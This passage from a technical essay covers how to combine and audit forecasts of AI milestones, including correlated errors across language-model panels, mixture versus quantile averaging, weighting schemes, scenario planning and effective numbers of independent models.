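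Numerical estimates avoid this problem, since their answers don't depend on chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods that reduce the influence of extreme answers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee different views. On questions with no single right answer, *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that a panel of sixteen models was equivalent to only 1.69 distinct voices.

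These results show that models share errors but don't explain why. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar methods of training models to be helpful, and similar architectures as causes, but tests none of them. None of the three studies measured whether models copy published AI forecasts. CUSP adds another possible reason for agreement, which is that the models' forecasts tended to cluster on a few dates. Two models can therefore name the same month because both tend to choose it, without having found the same evidence.

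A forecaster could normally learn how much to trust a panel from its record, but on distant AI milestones no panel has one yet.

### How much selecting for diversity recovers

A forecaster can choose models whose errors differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because those two models' forecasts were so similar.

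This supports the idea that adding a different model to the mix can improve it more than adding a slightly better one. But the researchers, who work at a forecasting company, chose the best mix on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so it would probably do worse on new questions. They also gave no confidence intervals.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used far more data. They divided 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared forecasts, and tested whether two weaker models could together match the best model in their group. They fitted the weights for combining forecasts on half of the data and tested them on the other half. At least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, but the researchers identified these pairs from the test results. Only 28% of all pairs succeeded with fitted weights, and 6% did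 with a plain average. Using three, four or five models instead of two improved the results little further.

Most of the gain in that study therefore depended on fitted weights, which can only be estimated from many resolved questions. Even the 28% may be slightly too high, because the random split could put closely related questions in both halves of the data.

Choosing models by how they reason requires no resolved questions, so it is the only one of these methods that a forecaster could apply directly to distant AI milestones, but it has the weakest support. Chetlapalli and colleagues compared 498 possible panels and found that, among panels of similar size, those whose members reasoned more differently did somewhat better on FutureX-Past, with a correlation of 0.21. They found no relationship on Bench to the Future. Panels chosen for maximum disagreement did not reliably beat random panels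 of the same size.

A forecaster could instead choose and weight models by their performance on AI questions that resolve within months, then use the same panel for distant ones. This is reasonable, but models that make different mistakes about next quarter's benchmark scores may still make similar mistakes about 2035. Until there is evidence that they don't, a panel's date for a distant milestone deserves roughly the weight of a single forecast in a larger ensemble, however many models agree on it.

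## Putting forecasts on a common footing and combining them

A language-model panel, an expert survey and a trend model belong in the same ensemble only if they forecast the same thing, and often they don't. Published forecasts differ in the milestone they predict, the wording of the question, the conditions they assume and the information their makers had. A combined date is meaningful only if the forecaster first reconciles these differences, which may require leaving some forecasts out.

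### Two definitions, 69 years apart

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, a milestone they called full automation of labour. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that meet the first definition should meet the second at about the same time. But the combined forecast gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, were much closer together.

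Grace and colleagues do not know the cause of the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, people considered four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have counted the time companies would take to adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Similar gaps of more than 60 years appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

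Whether to average the two dates depends on why they differ. If people had two different events in mind, the average (about 2081) is not a forecast of either one. If they had the same event in mind and the wording changed their answers, averaging is reasonable. Grace and colleagues averaged across another wording effect. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the first milestone 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally in the published figure.

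Milestones with the same label can have different definitions. Researchers often shorten the first milestone to HLMI, for high-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the same initials for human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Specialists also mix up the definitions. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues attach a third, looser definition to the 2047 forecast and summarise full automation of labour as requiring deployment. Copying each definition from the original questionnaire is safest.

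Sarma and colleagues do offer a useful way to sort milestones, into three stages:

- **Capability:** an AI system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** widely used products or workflows include that ability.
- **Social change:** the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure.

A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because AI could reach human level years before it has a major effect on jobs. There is no standard delay for converting one forecast into the other, because technologies spread at very different speeds. ChatGPT, for instance, reached 100 million users in two months.

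### Removing the conditions

Some forecasts hold only under a condition that readers easily overlook. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The 50% chance by 2050 that this implies is conditional, so the unconditional chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

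The experts' other dates convert the same way. Their 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%, and their 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the headline date of 2050. This estimate is approximate, because the people who thought AGI most likely may also have expected it soonest. It is also an estimate of when the panel would agree, which might be well after AGI itself arrives.

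The AI Futures Project's dates for the Automated Coder (AC) have a different condition, that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. To remove it, a forecaster needs two further estimates:

P(AC by *t*) = P(no slowdown) × P(AC by *t* if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AC by *t* if slowdown).

Suppose a forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by some date. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, which would reduce AC's chance to 10%, the unconditional chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

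The same formula can check whether someone's forecasts are consistent. In the growth survey, the economists' forecasts for the three scenarios average 2.5% a year when weighted by the probability they gave each scenario, the same as their overall forecast.

### Converting a forecast or leaving it out

A forecaster can work through the members like this:

1. **Write the target question.** State the milestone, the stage, the conditions and the date up to which information counts.
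2. **Check each member's original wording and age.** The combined forecast for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so an old survey can mislead even if its definition fits. Three days before the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, METR published a time horizon about twice as long as the previous record, so even answers to one survey may rest on different information.
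3. **Put all members under the same conditions**, using the formula above.
4. **Convert the milestone by adding a delay.** If the delay is independent of the first date, the means add and so do the variances. A forecast of 2029 with a standard deviation of 2 years, plus a delay of 1.5 years with a standard deviation of 1.5, becomes 2030.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5.
5. **If nobody can estimate the delay, use the forecast as a limit.** An easier milestone can't be less likely by a given year than a harder one that includes it. A 30% chance of full automation by 2040 therefore implies at least a 30% chance of automated programming by then.
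6. **Otherwise, leave the forecast out** and report it separately, with the reason.

It is best to decide which forecasts to exclude before looking at their dates. Almost every AI forecast has some flaw in its definition, and someone who has seen the dates could easily notice only the flaws in the forecasts they dislike.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Once the members are comparable, the forecaster can combine them in a mixture, which averages their probabilities for each date:

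F(*t*) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(*t*),

where Fᵢ(*t*) is member *i*'s probability that the milestone arrives by date *t*, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The published survey result of 2047 comes from a mixture, since Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If member *i* has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the weighted average of the means, then

variance of the mixture = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

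The first term is the average of the members' variances, and the second is the variance of their means. A mixture is therefore wider when the members' means are further apart.

Quantile averaging instead averages the dates at each probability *p*:

Q(*p*) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(*p*).

Quantile averaging sets each percentile of the combined forecast to the average of the members' values at that percentile, so the combined 10th percentile is the average of the members' 10th percentiles. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that this method gives the same mean as a mixture of the members' distributions, and that its variance is never larger than the mixture's.

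Take two invented models with equal weights. Model A's forecast is a normal distribution around 2028 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and model B's is a normal distribution around 2034 with a standard deviation of 3 years. Both combinations have a mean of 2031. The mixture's variance is

(1.5² + 3²)/2 + (3² + 3²)/2 = 5.6 + 9 = 14.6,

so its standard deviation is 3.8 years, and more than 60% of the variance comes from the disagreement between the models. The quantile average of two normal distributions is also normal, and its standard deviation is the average of theirs, 2.25 years.

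The table includes a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the n members' odds and takes the nth root. Dates are in decimal years, so 2026.7 is September 2026.

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance before 2028 | Chance after start of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2028.0 | 2026.1–2029.9 | 50% | almost 0 |
| Model B | 2034.0 | 2030.2–2037.8 | 2% | 25% |
| Mixture | 2030.0 | 2026.7–2036.5 | 26% | 13% |
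| Quantile average | 2031.0 | 2028.1–2033.9 | 9% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2030.0 | 2027.7–2032.0 | 13% | 0.01% |

The choice of method matters a lot to a government that needs to know the risk of arrival before 2028, because the same models and weights give 26% with the mixture and 9% with the quantile average. The mixture has two peaks, near 2028 and 2034, with a dip around 2031. The quantile average has its only peak at 2031, a date to which both models assign a fairly low probability. The geometric mean of odds almost rules out a date after 2036, because model A puts the probability of arrival by then close to 1, and when odds are multiplied, a probability that extreme largely overrides the other model's forecast.

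The method of combining forecasts matters less when the members overlap more. Atkinson recombined a set of individual AGI forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2043. The results were similar to those of the original method.

### When each method is right

The mixture is the right choice if the members represent rival explanations, one of which may be roughly correct. If they are noisy estimates of the same thing, their differences are errors that should cancel, so quantile averaging is better. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, therefore choose between the methods based on context.

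Models A and B look like rival explanations. Their 80% intervals don't overlap, so at least one must miss the true date. Perhaps A assumes that AI will speed up its own development and B assumes that it won't. Any compromise between them describes a world that neither model's builder expects. Five runs of one language model on one question are much more like noisy measurements, so quantile averaging suits them better.

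However, a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts has too wide a range, because each forecast's range already allows for its own errors and the mixture adds the disagreement between forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves for a broad class of scoring rules that if every member's stated uncertainty matches its average error, the mixture is underconfident, and that this gets worse as the members disagree more. Quantile averaging is better calibrated in that case, though still not perfectly. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites studies in which quantile averaging also performed better in practice, including one with heavily biased members.

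The argument assumes that the members' own ranges are wide enough. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that if they are too narrow, averaging quantiles can leave the combined range too narrow as well. It proposes a method between quantile averaging and a mixture, and recommends testing which works best in each application. Nobody can run that test on AI milestones yet, but the AI Futures Project's August simulations implied that the pace the group inferred in November was very unlikely, which is a sign of overconfidence. A mixture therefore seems the safer default for distant AI milestones.

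A mixture is also more practical because many AI forecasts leave some chance that the milestone never arrives. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100 has no 90th percentile before 2100, so there is no date to average at that percentile. A mixture needs only each member's probability for each date.

### Choosing the weights

In principle, better members should count for more. The difficulty is finding out which members are better.

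| Method | How it sets the weights | What it needs | What AI forecasting lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | One vote per member | A sensible list of members | An agreed rule for who gets a vote |
| Past accuracy | Smaller past errors earn more weight | A record for each member | Resolved milestone forecasts |
| Bayesian model averaging | Raises the weight of members that gave the observed data a higher probability | Data that every member gave a probability to | Members that predict the same intermediate events |
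| Stacking | Picks the weights with which the combination would have scored best | Many outcomes not used to build the members | More than a handful of comparable outcomes |
| Judgement | Someone decides | People who know the members well | Evidence that these people judge well |

*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes the equally weighted mixture as hard to beat in practice, since fitted weights add their own errors. But someone still has to decide which models to include. If one group submits three versions of its model and another submits one, the first group has three quarters of the weight, and this imbalance is a bigger problem when the models are correlated.

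Forecasts are hard to weight by past accuracy because there is no track record to use. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. There is no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for AGI. For human forecasters, as for language models, accuracy on short-term questions may not mean accuracy on long-term ones.

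Cressie and colleagues developed weights for cases with almost no direct observations. They compare many outputs from each team, such as those for different regions and seasons, estimate how much each team's outputs vary around the consensus, and weight the teams in inverse proportion to that variance. A model that forecasts AI usually gives just one date for a milestone, so its variance can't be estimated this way. Using its stated uncertainty instead would be a mistake. If model A's stated standard deviation were half of model B's, A would get 80% of the weight and B 20%, simply because A's builder was more confident.

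Bayesian model averaging multiplies each member's old weight by the probability it assigned to what then happened, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This can start before the milestone arrives, because every year without it is evidence against the models that forecast an early arrival. Model A starts with a weight of 50%. If the milestone still hasn't arrived, that weight falls to 43% by the start of 2027, 34% by 2028, 21% by 2029 and 9% by 2030. The method works, but it takes years to settle the question, and by then the early warning is no longer useful. It also assumes that one of the members is right, and if they are all wrong, the weight still concentrates on the least bad one.

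Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on past outcomes, without assuming that any member is true. It can therefore keep a mediocre member whose errors offset another's. Forecasters could use it for benchmark scores, where results arrive every few months, although the outcomes overlap and the trend has already changed once. For AC, there are no outcomes from which to choose the weights.

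That leaves judgement, which the AI Futures Project used to weight its three anchors and Epoch AI used to weight older forecasts. Forecasters can at least show how much the choice of weights changes the result. If the weight on model A rises from 25% to 75%, the mixture's median moves from late 2032 to mid-2028, but its 10th percentile moves by only about a year, from mid-2027 to spring 2026. People who disagree strongly about the weights may therefore still agree about how soon the milestone could plausibly arrive, which is often more useful for safety planning than the median.

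### Manski's case for keeping the models apart

Manski thinks researchers should not combine models when the evidence doesn't show which is more accurate. His main example is climate science, where almost all methods turn an ensemble into a single projected path. He identifies two reasons for this practice and finds neither convincing.

One reason to average forecasts is that averages have been more accurate than individual models. But the Brier-score identity for language-model panels shows that an average forecast can't score worse than its members do on average, even if all the models are terrible. The other reason is that modellers believe policymakers want a single projection. Manski calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning precise conclusions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them.

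He would rather give decision-makers the whole set of credible models and have them look for a policy that does tolerably well under each. An invented example shows how definitions of "tolerably well" differ. Suppose a government is deciding when to build an agency to test advanced AI. The numbers are each policy's benefit if a milestone arrives before 2030 and if it arrives later. A policy's regret is how far its benefit falls short of the best available in the same situation.

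| Policy | Early arrival | Late arrival | Worst benefit | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 70 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Build in stages | 55 | 80 | 55 | 15 |
| Wait | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |

The *maximin* rule picks the policy with the best worst case, which is to build now. The *minimax-regret* rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is to build in stages. Neither rule uses probabilities. A government that accepts probabilities can instead maximise expected benefit.

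Manski favours minimax regret in several of his applications, partly because it can lead a planner to diversify. For example, a government might have two retraining schemes for displaced workers, where scheme A would get between 40% and 70% of them back into work and scheme B between 30% and 90%. Putting everyone in A could turn out 50 percentage points worse than putting everyone in B, and the reverse could turn out 40 points worse. If the government sends 56% of the workers to B and the rest to A, the result can be at most about 22 points worse than using the better scheme alone.

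The approach still requires someone to judge which models are credible. A model that barely qualifies can determine the policy, even though a slightly less credible one would have no influence. Manski also assumes that the truth is somewhere in the set of credible models, and he acknowledges that decision theory doesn't handle possibilities nobody has thought of. *Decision-making under model misspecification*, which is about climate policy, instead assumes that every model is wrong to some degree.

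### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments already use something like Manski's approach. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four classes of scenario for the OECD:

- **Progress stalls:** AI can do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably.
- **Progress slows:** AI can do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
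- **Progress continues:** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month.
- **Progress accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible but assign no probabilities, because the uncertainty is too great and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. Their evidence ends in October 2025. On METR's software tasks, AI already appears to have passed the level where the first scenario has it stuck in 2030. Scenarios need revising as much as forecasts do, and removing one requires a judgement about its probability.

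The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, also without likelihoods. AI progress slows in two (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues at the current rate in two (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy), and accelerates rapidly in one (Take-Off). The scenarios within each pair differ in, for example, how many people lose their jobs and how well security measures work. All five leave out UK government action so that officials can add a proposed policy to each and see where it fails.

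The UK scenarios are not a sample of likely futures. For the original 2023 set, the Government Office for Science took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It dropped the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office kept broadly the same framework for the new set. It states that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so they cannot be given probabilities that add up to 100%.

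Readers may still assign probabilities by treating every scenario as equally likely, which would give the fastest-progress scenario a 25% chance in the OECD set and 20% in the UK set. These figures differ only because the teams wrote different numbers of scenarios about slower progress.

Sarma and colleagues, who write mainly for US policymakers, also advise against planning around a single date. They compare AGI to a military contingency, which planners prepare for if it is plausible and serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend some investments whatever the date, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. Strict near-term safety rules or a wait-and-see approach to jobs make sense only for some dates, so officials should say which dates they are assuming and what would change their minds. Suggested triggers for a review include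 AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

The right evidence to act on also depends on the policy. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want security policy to respond to capabilities and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Labour policy can respond to measured effects on jobs, as long as governments have built the support systems beforehand. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that a trigger will automatically lead to action, since AI has already passed several supposedly important thresholds without much change in policy.

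### Why decisions still need probabilities

Scenarios work well for finding the weak points of a plan, but a government can't use them alone to decide how much to spend on fixing each one. Sarma and colleagues recognise that if a catastrophic outcome is enough to justify preparation, it can justify almost any amount of it. Money spent on one scenario is not available for another, so anyone setting a budget treats some futures as more likely or more important than others, even if they never write down the numbers. In the testing-agency example, a government that waits in order to maximise the expected benefit is acting as if the probability of early arrival were below 18%.

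Combining forecasts also meets a technical need, because a date for AC may be just one input to a model of growth or public finances. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* describes the same situation in medicine, where analyses of a treatment's cost-effectiveness often need a single distribution from several experts. Running the larger model separately for every expert and every other uncertain assumption would produce more results than a decision-maker could use.

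The probabilities often don't need to be precise. In the example, building in stages has the highest expected benefit whenever the probability of early arrival is between 18% and 57%. Model A puts the probability of arrival before 2030 at 91%, and model B puts it at 9%, so building in stages is the best choice for any weight on model A from about 11% to 59%. Two officials who would put the weight at 20% and 50% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should build in stages. A third who would put it at 80% should build now, so this official's disagreement with the other two affects the decision. A forecaster can help all three by publishing each model's distribution alongside the mixture, so that they can apply their own weights.

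## Measuring the spread and finding shared assumptions

When a forecaster publishes every member's forecast next to the mixture, readers can see how far apart the members are but not how far all of them might be from the truth, because a shared assumption moves every forecast in the same direction. To judge how much uncertainty the spread leaves out, a forecaster needs to know how strongly the members' errors are correlated and which shared assumptions cause the correlation.

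### What the spread leaves out

Suppose each member's error has two parts, one that all members share and one of its own. The shared part cancels when you subtract one member's forecast from another's, so the difference between two members depends only on their own parts. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*, the shared part has variance *r*σ², and on average

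observed variance between members = (1 − r)σ².

To recover σ², a forecaster divides the observed variance by 1 − r. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2018) derived this correction for climate models and applied it to 15 models' projections of UK temperature. The correction doubles the variance if the correlation r is 0.5, and if r is 0.75 it quadruples the variance and so doubles the standard deviation.

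Jewson and Hawkins tried four correlations between 0 and 0.75. They did not know which was right, and thought even 0.99 was possible, which would make the standard deviation ten times as large. They admit they replaced an arbitrary widening of the range with an arbitrary correlation. This is still progress, because forecasters could eventually measure the correlation.

### The effective number of models

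Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. The variance of the average error of *n* members is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of *m* independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The denominator equals nr + (1 − r), which is at least nr. So for any positive correlation r, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many members the ensemble has.

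| Correlation of errors | 3 members | 16 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If an ensemble has sixteen members and a correlation of 0.5, adding a thousand more would raise the effective number of members only from 1.9 to just under 2. Halving the correlation instead would raise it to 3.4. It is usually better to look for a member that uses different evidence than to add more of the same kind.

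Correlated errors make the spread understate each forecast's uncertainty and also reduce the effective number of independent forecasts. Suppose three forecasts of a milestone give dates with a standard deviation of four months. If their errors are independent, the average date has a standard error of 4/√3, or 2.3 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, each forecast's true standard deviation is eight months and the three are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasts. The standard error is then 8/√1.2, or 7.3 months, more than three times as large for the same dates.

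The formula is exact if the members have equal error variances and equal weights, in which case *r* can be the average over all pairs. It also assumes that the errors average zero in the long run. Software normally subtracts each member's average error before calculating a correlation, so if every member is always a year late, that error doesn't affect *r*. Forecasters should report the average error separately.

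### Similar forecasts and similar errors

The formula needs the correlation between errors, which can be very different from the correlation between forecasts. Accurate members make similar forecasts because they are all close to the truth. Suppose sixteen members forecast the scores on many benchmarks. The true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each member makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any two members' forecasts then have a correlation of 15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9. Putting 0.9 into the formula would make the sixteen members seem equivalent to 1.1 independent members, but their errors are uncorrelated, so the correct number is sixteen.

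Models that forecast different dates can still share an assumption. For example, two models might use the same projection of computing power, but one might define the milestone more strictly and so always give a date two years later. The gap makes the models look independent, but an error in the projection would move both dates.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* cites two 2025 studies which found that the errors of more accurate language models were more strongly correlated than those of weaker ones, even across companies and architectures. Weaker models' errors can also be strongly correlated. The fifteen small models that estimated quantities had error correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 by the more robust methods, which by the formula makes them equivalent to about 1.4 to 1.6 independent models.

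### How sixteen models became 1.69 voices

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can't correlate the models' errors, so they can measure only how similar the answers are. In the August 2026 study, Vega-Barbas and colleagues had sixteen models from ten families interpret fifteen invented psychotherapy cases, with each model interpreting each case thirty times. After removing broken outputs, they had 7,082 texts. They used an embedding model to convert each text into a list of 3,072 numbers so they could calculate the similarity of every pair of texts in a round.

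They then found the eigenvalues of each round's similarity matrix and divided them by their sum, which gives up to sixteen positive numbers λᵢ that add up to 1. The effective number of voices, known as the Vendi Score, is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is 1 for sixteen identical texts and 16 for sixteen completely unrelated ones. For two texts with a similarity of 0.9, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. The sixteen-model panel's score ranged from 1.52 to 1.91 and averaged 1.69.

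For comparison, sixteen texts that a single model had written about the same case averaged 1.43 voices, so using sixteen different models added only about a quarter of a voice. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the prompt listed ten schools of therapy in an order that changed between rounds, which made the single model's texts more varied than they would have been with a fixed order.

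The Vendi Score of 1.69 is not directly comparable to the 1.9 that the correlation formula gives for sixteen members with *r* = 0.5, although the numbers are close. If every pair of texts had a similarity of 0.9, the Vendi Score would be 1.76, while a correlation of 0.9 would give an effective number of 1.1. The study is good evidence that counting models exaggerates the variety of their views, but it does not provide a value of *r* for a panel that forecasts AI milestones.

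It also gives a reason not to use spread to measure how open a question is. A clinician had designed seven of the cases to allow several interpretations, yet the models' texts were no more varied on those seven (1.68 voices) than on the other eight (about 1.70). Nobody had independently checked that the seven cases were more open, so either the cases or the measure could be at fault.

### Related models in climate science

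Climate modellers know their models are related, because research centres often maintain several versions of a model and share components with other centres. In *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*, Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) criticise two common ways of interpreting such an ensemble. One treats each model as the truth plus an error of its own, which implies that adding models makes the average ever more precise. The other treats the Earth as one more model in the set, which ignores errors that all the models share.

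They instead set the variance that describes uncertainty about the real climate to κ² times the variance between models, where κ is at least 1. A κ of 1.2 widens the standard deviation by 20%, as does a correlation of about 0.3 in Jewson and Hawkins' formula. The right κ for the future can't be calculated from the models' results, so someone has to choose it.

*Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, a later analysis by Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022), shows how much related models can affect a forecast. Using 13 models with few components in common, the researchers calculated a 72% chance that global temperature in 2100 would be more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level under a moderate-emissions scenario. With all 24 suitable models, the chance rose to 85%. The added models included further versions of the two with the strongest estimated warming effect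 from carbon dioxide. But some came from centres that the smaller set had left out, so part of the increase may reflect new information.

The median warming by the end of the century rose by only 0.1°C. The probability changed so much because 2°C was near the middle of the forecast, where a small shift moves a lot of probability across the threshold. AI forecasts have the same weakness. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder (AC) was November 2027, so a shift of a few months could noticeably change the probability of AC by the end of 2027.

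### Auditing an ensemble of AI forecasts

An audit starts with a table of what went into each ensemble member. The table below covers the AI Futures Project's three anchors, a plain extrapolation of METR's time horizons, and Epoch AI's growth model GATE.

| Member | Main data | Main equations | Influential parameters | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon anchor | METR's time horizons, effective compute | Faster-than-exponential trend inside the AI Futures Model | Horizon required for AC, speed-up of successive doublings | AI Futures Project |
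| Uplift anchor | Staff surveys, mainly Anthropic's | S-shaped curve for automated coding tasks inside the AI Futures Model | Uplift today and its growth rate | AI Futures Project |
| Revenue anchor | Leading developer's revenue, ECI | Exponential relationship between revenue and ECI inside the AI Futures Model | Revenue at AC, growth rate of revenue | AI Futures Project |
| Time-horizon extrapolation | METR's time horizons | Exponential trend over release dates | First year of the trend, horizon required for the milestone | METR |
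| GATE | Little calibration with real-world data so far | Effective compute automates tasks, and extra output funds more compute | Compute needed for automation, behaviour of investors | Epoch AI |

GATE forecasts automation and growth, so a forecaster would have to convert its results before comparing them with a date for AC. Even so, the table shows where one error could affect several forecasts. METR's time horizons appear in two rows, so a forecaster who added the plain extrapolation to the anchors would mostly be counting METR's tasks twice. GATE has different authors and equations, but like the anchors, it assumes that effective compute drives automation. If something else limited progress, such as a shortage of suitable training data, all of these models could forecast automation too early.

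The table shows which items are shared, but not how much each one matters. To find out, the forecaster can **change one shared item at a time** and rerun every member that uses it. In the earlier invented example, two anchors put AC at ECI scores of 185 and 200. The index starts from 161 and rises by 15 points a year.

| Change | First anchor | Second anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 31 months | 12 months |
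| Start 3 points lower | 22 months | 34 months | 12 months |
| Growth of 10 points a year | 29 months | 47 months | 18 months |

An error in the starting score doesn't change the difference between the anchors, so nobody could detect it from the spread. An error in the growth rate moves both dates by almost as much as the original gap between them, or more. The largest known effect of this kind on a real AC date is about two decades, and it comes from the parameter for how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get shorter.

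The next test is to **leave members out**, both individually and in groups. Suppose three members based on METR's data all give 2028, and two others give 2032 and 2034. The average is 2030. Leaving out one METR-based member moves it by only six months, because two near-copies remain, while leaving out all three moves it to 2033. Sansom and colleagues' 2022 analysis used a different version of this test, hiding one climate model's simulated future and predicting it from the others. The predictions were reliable, but this test can't detect an error that every model shares, because the hidden model has it too.

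Forecasters shouldn't permanently drop a member just because it is an outlier. In an earlier three-model panel, GPT-4o was the most frequent outlier on 13 of the 15 cases. In the sixteen-model study, it was the most frequent outlier on only two, because two of the new models usually differed more from the rest.

**Splitting the variance by source** shows which choices produce the spread. The simplest method is to run every combination of choices. Suppose one forecaster's parameters give 2027 with one anchor and 2028 with another, and a second forecaster's give 2030 and 2031. The total variance is 2.5. The forecasters' averages are 2027.5 and 2030.5, with a variance of 2.25, so the choice of forecaster accounts for 90% of the total and the choice of anchor for 10%. In the August forecast, too, the three anchors gave similar dates, while the three forecasters' final medians were more than two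 years apart. An input that stays the same in every run adds nothing to this variance, however uncertain it is.

The last step is to **correlate the errors in backtests**, the only one of the five that measures *r* directly. Jewson and Hawkins suggest tuning each climate model on data up to 1980, then up to 1985 and so on, forecasting from each date, and comparing the errors. This would give only four 15-year forecasts. An AI forecaster could refit several trends at different past dates and forecast the ECI or the time horizon six months later, but this record is also short. With twelve independent backtests and an estimated correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.83. Three members could then be equivalent to anywhere from 1.1 independent models to slightly more than three.

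A high correlation in these backtests wouldn't prove that the members had copied from one another. For example, any method that extended the older trend would have failed to predict the arrival of reasoning models. Until longer records exist, the most honest approach is to show the result for several values of *r*, as Jewson and Hawkins did.

### Do time horizons describe real work?

METR's time horizons deserve a closer look than any other shared input because so many forecasts use them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (a November 2026 essay also titled *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam bases this on records of how well AI agents complete research tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

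At 80% success, Naam puts the time horizon at about 9 minutes on Google's tasks and 16 minutes on OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

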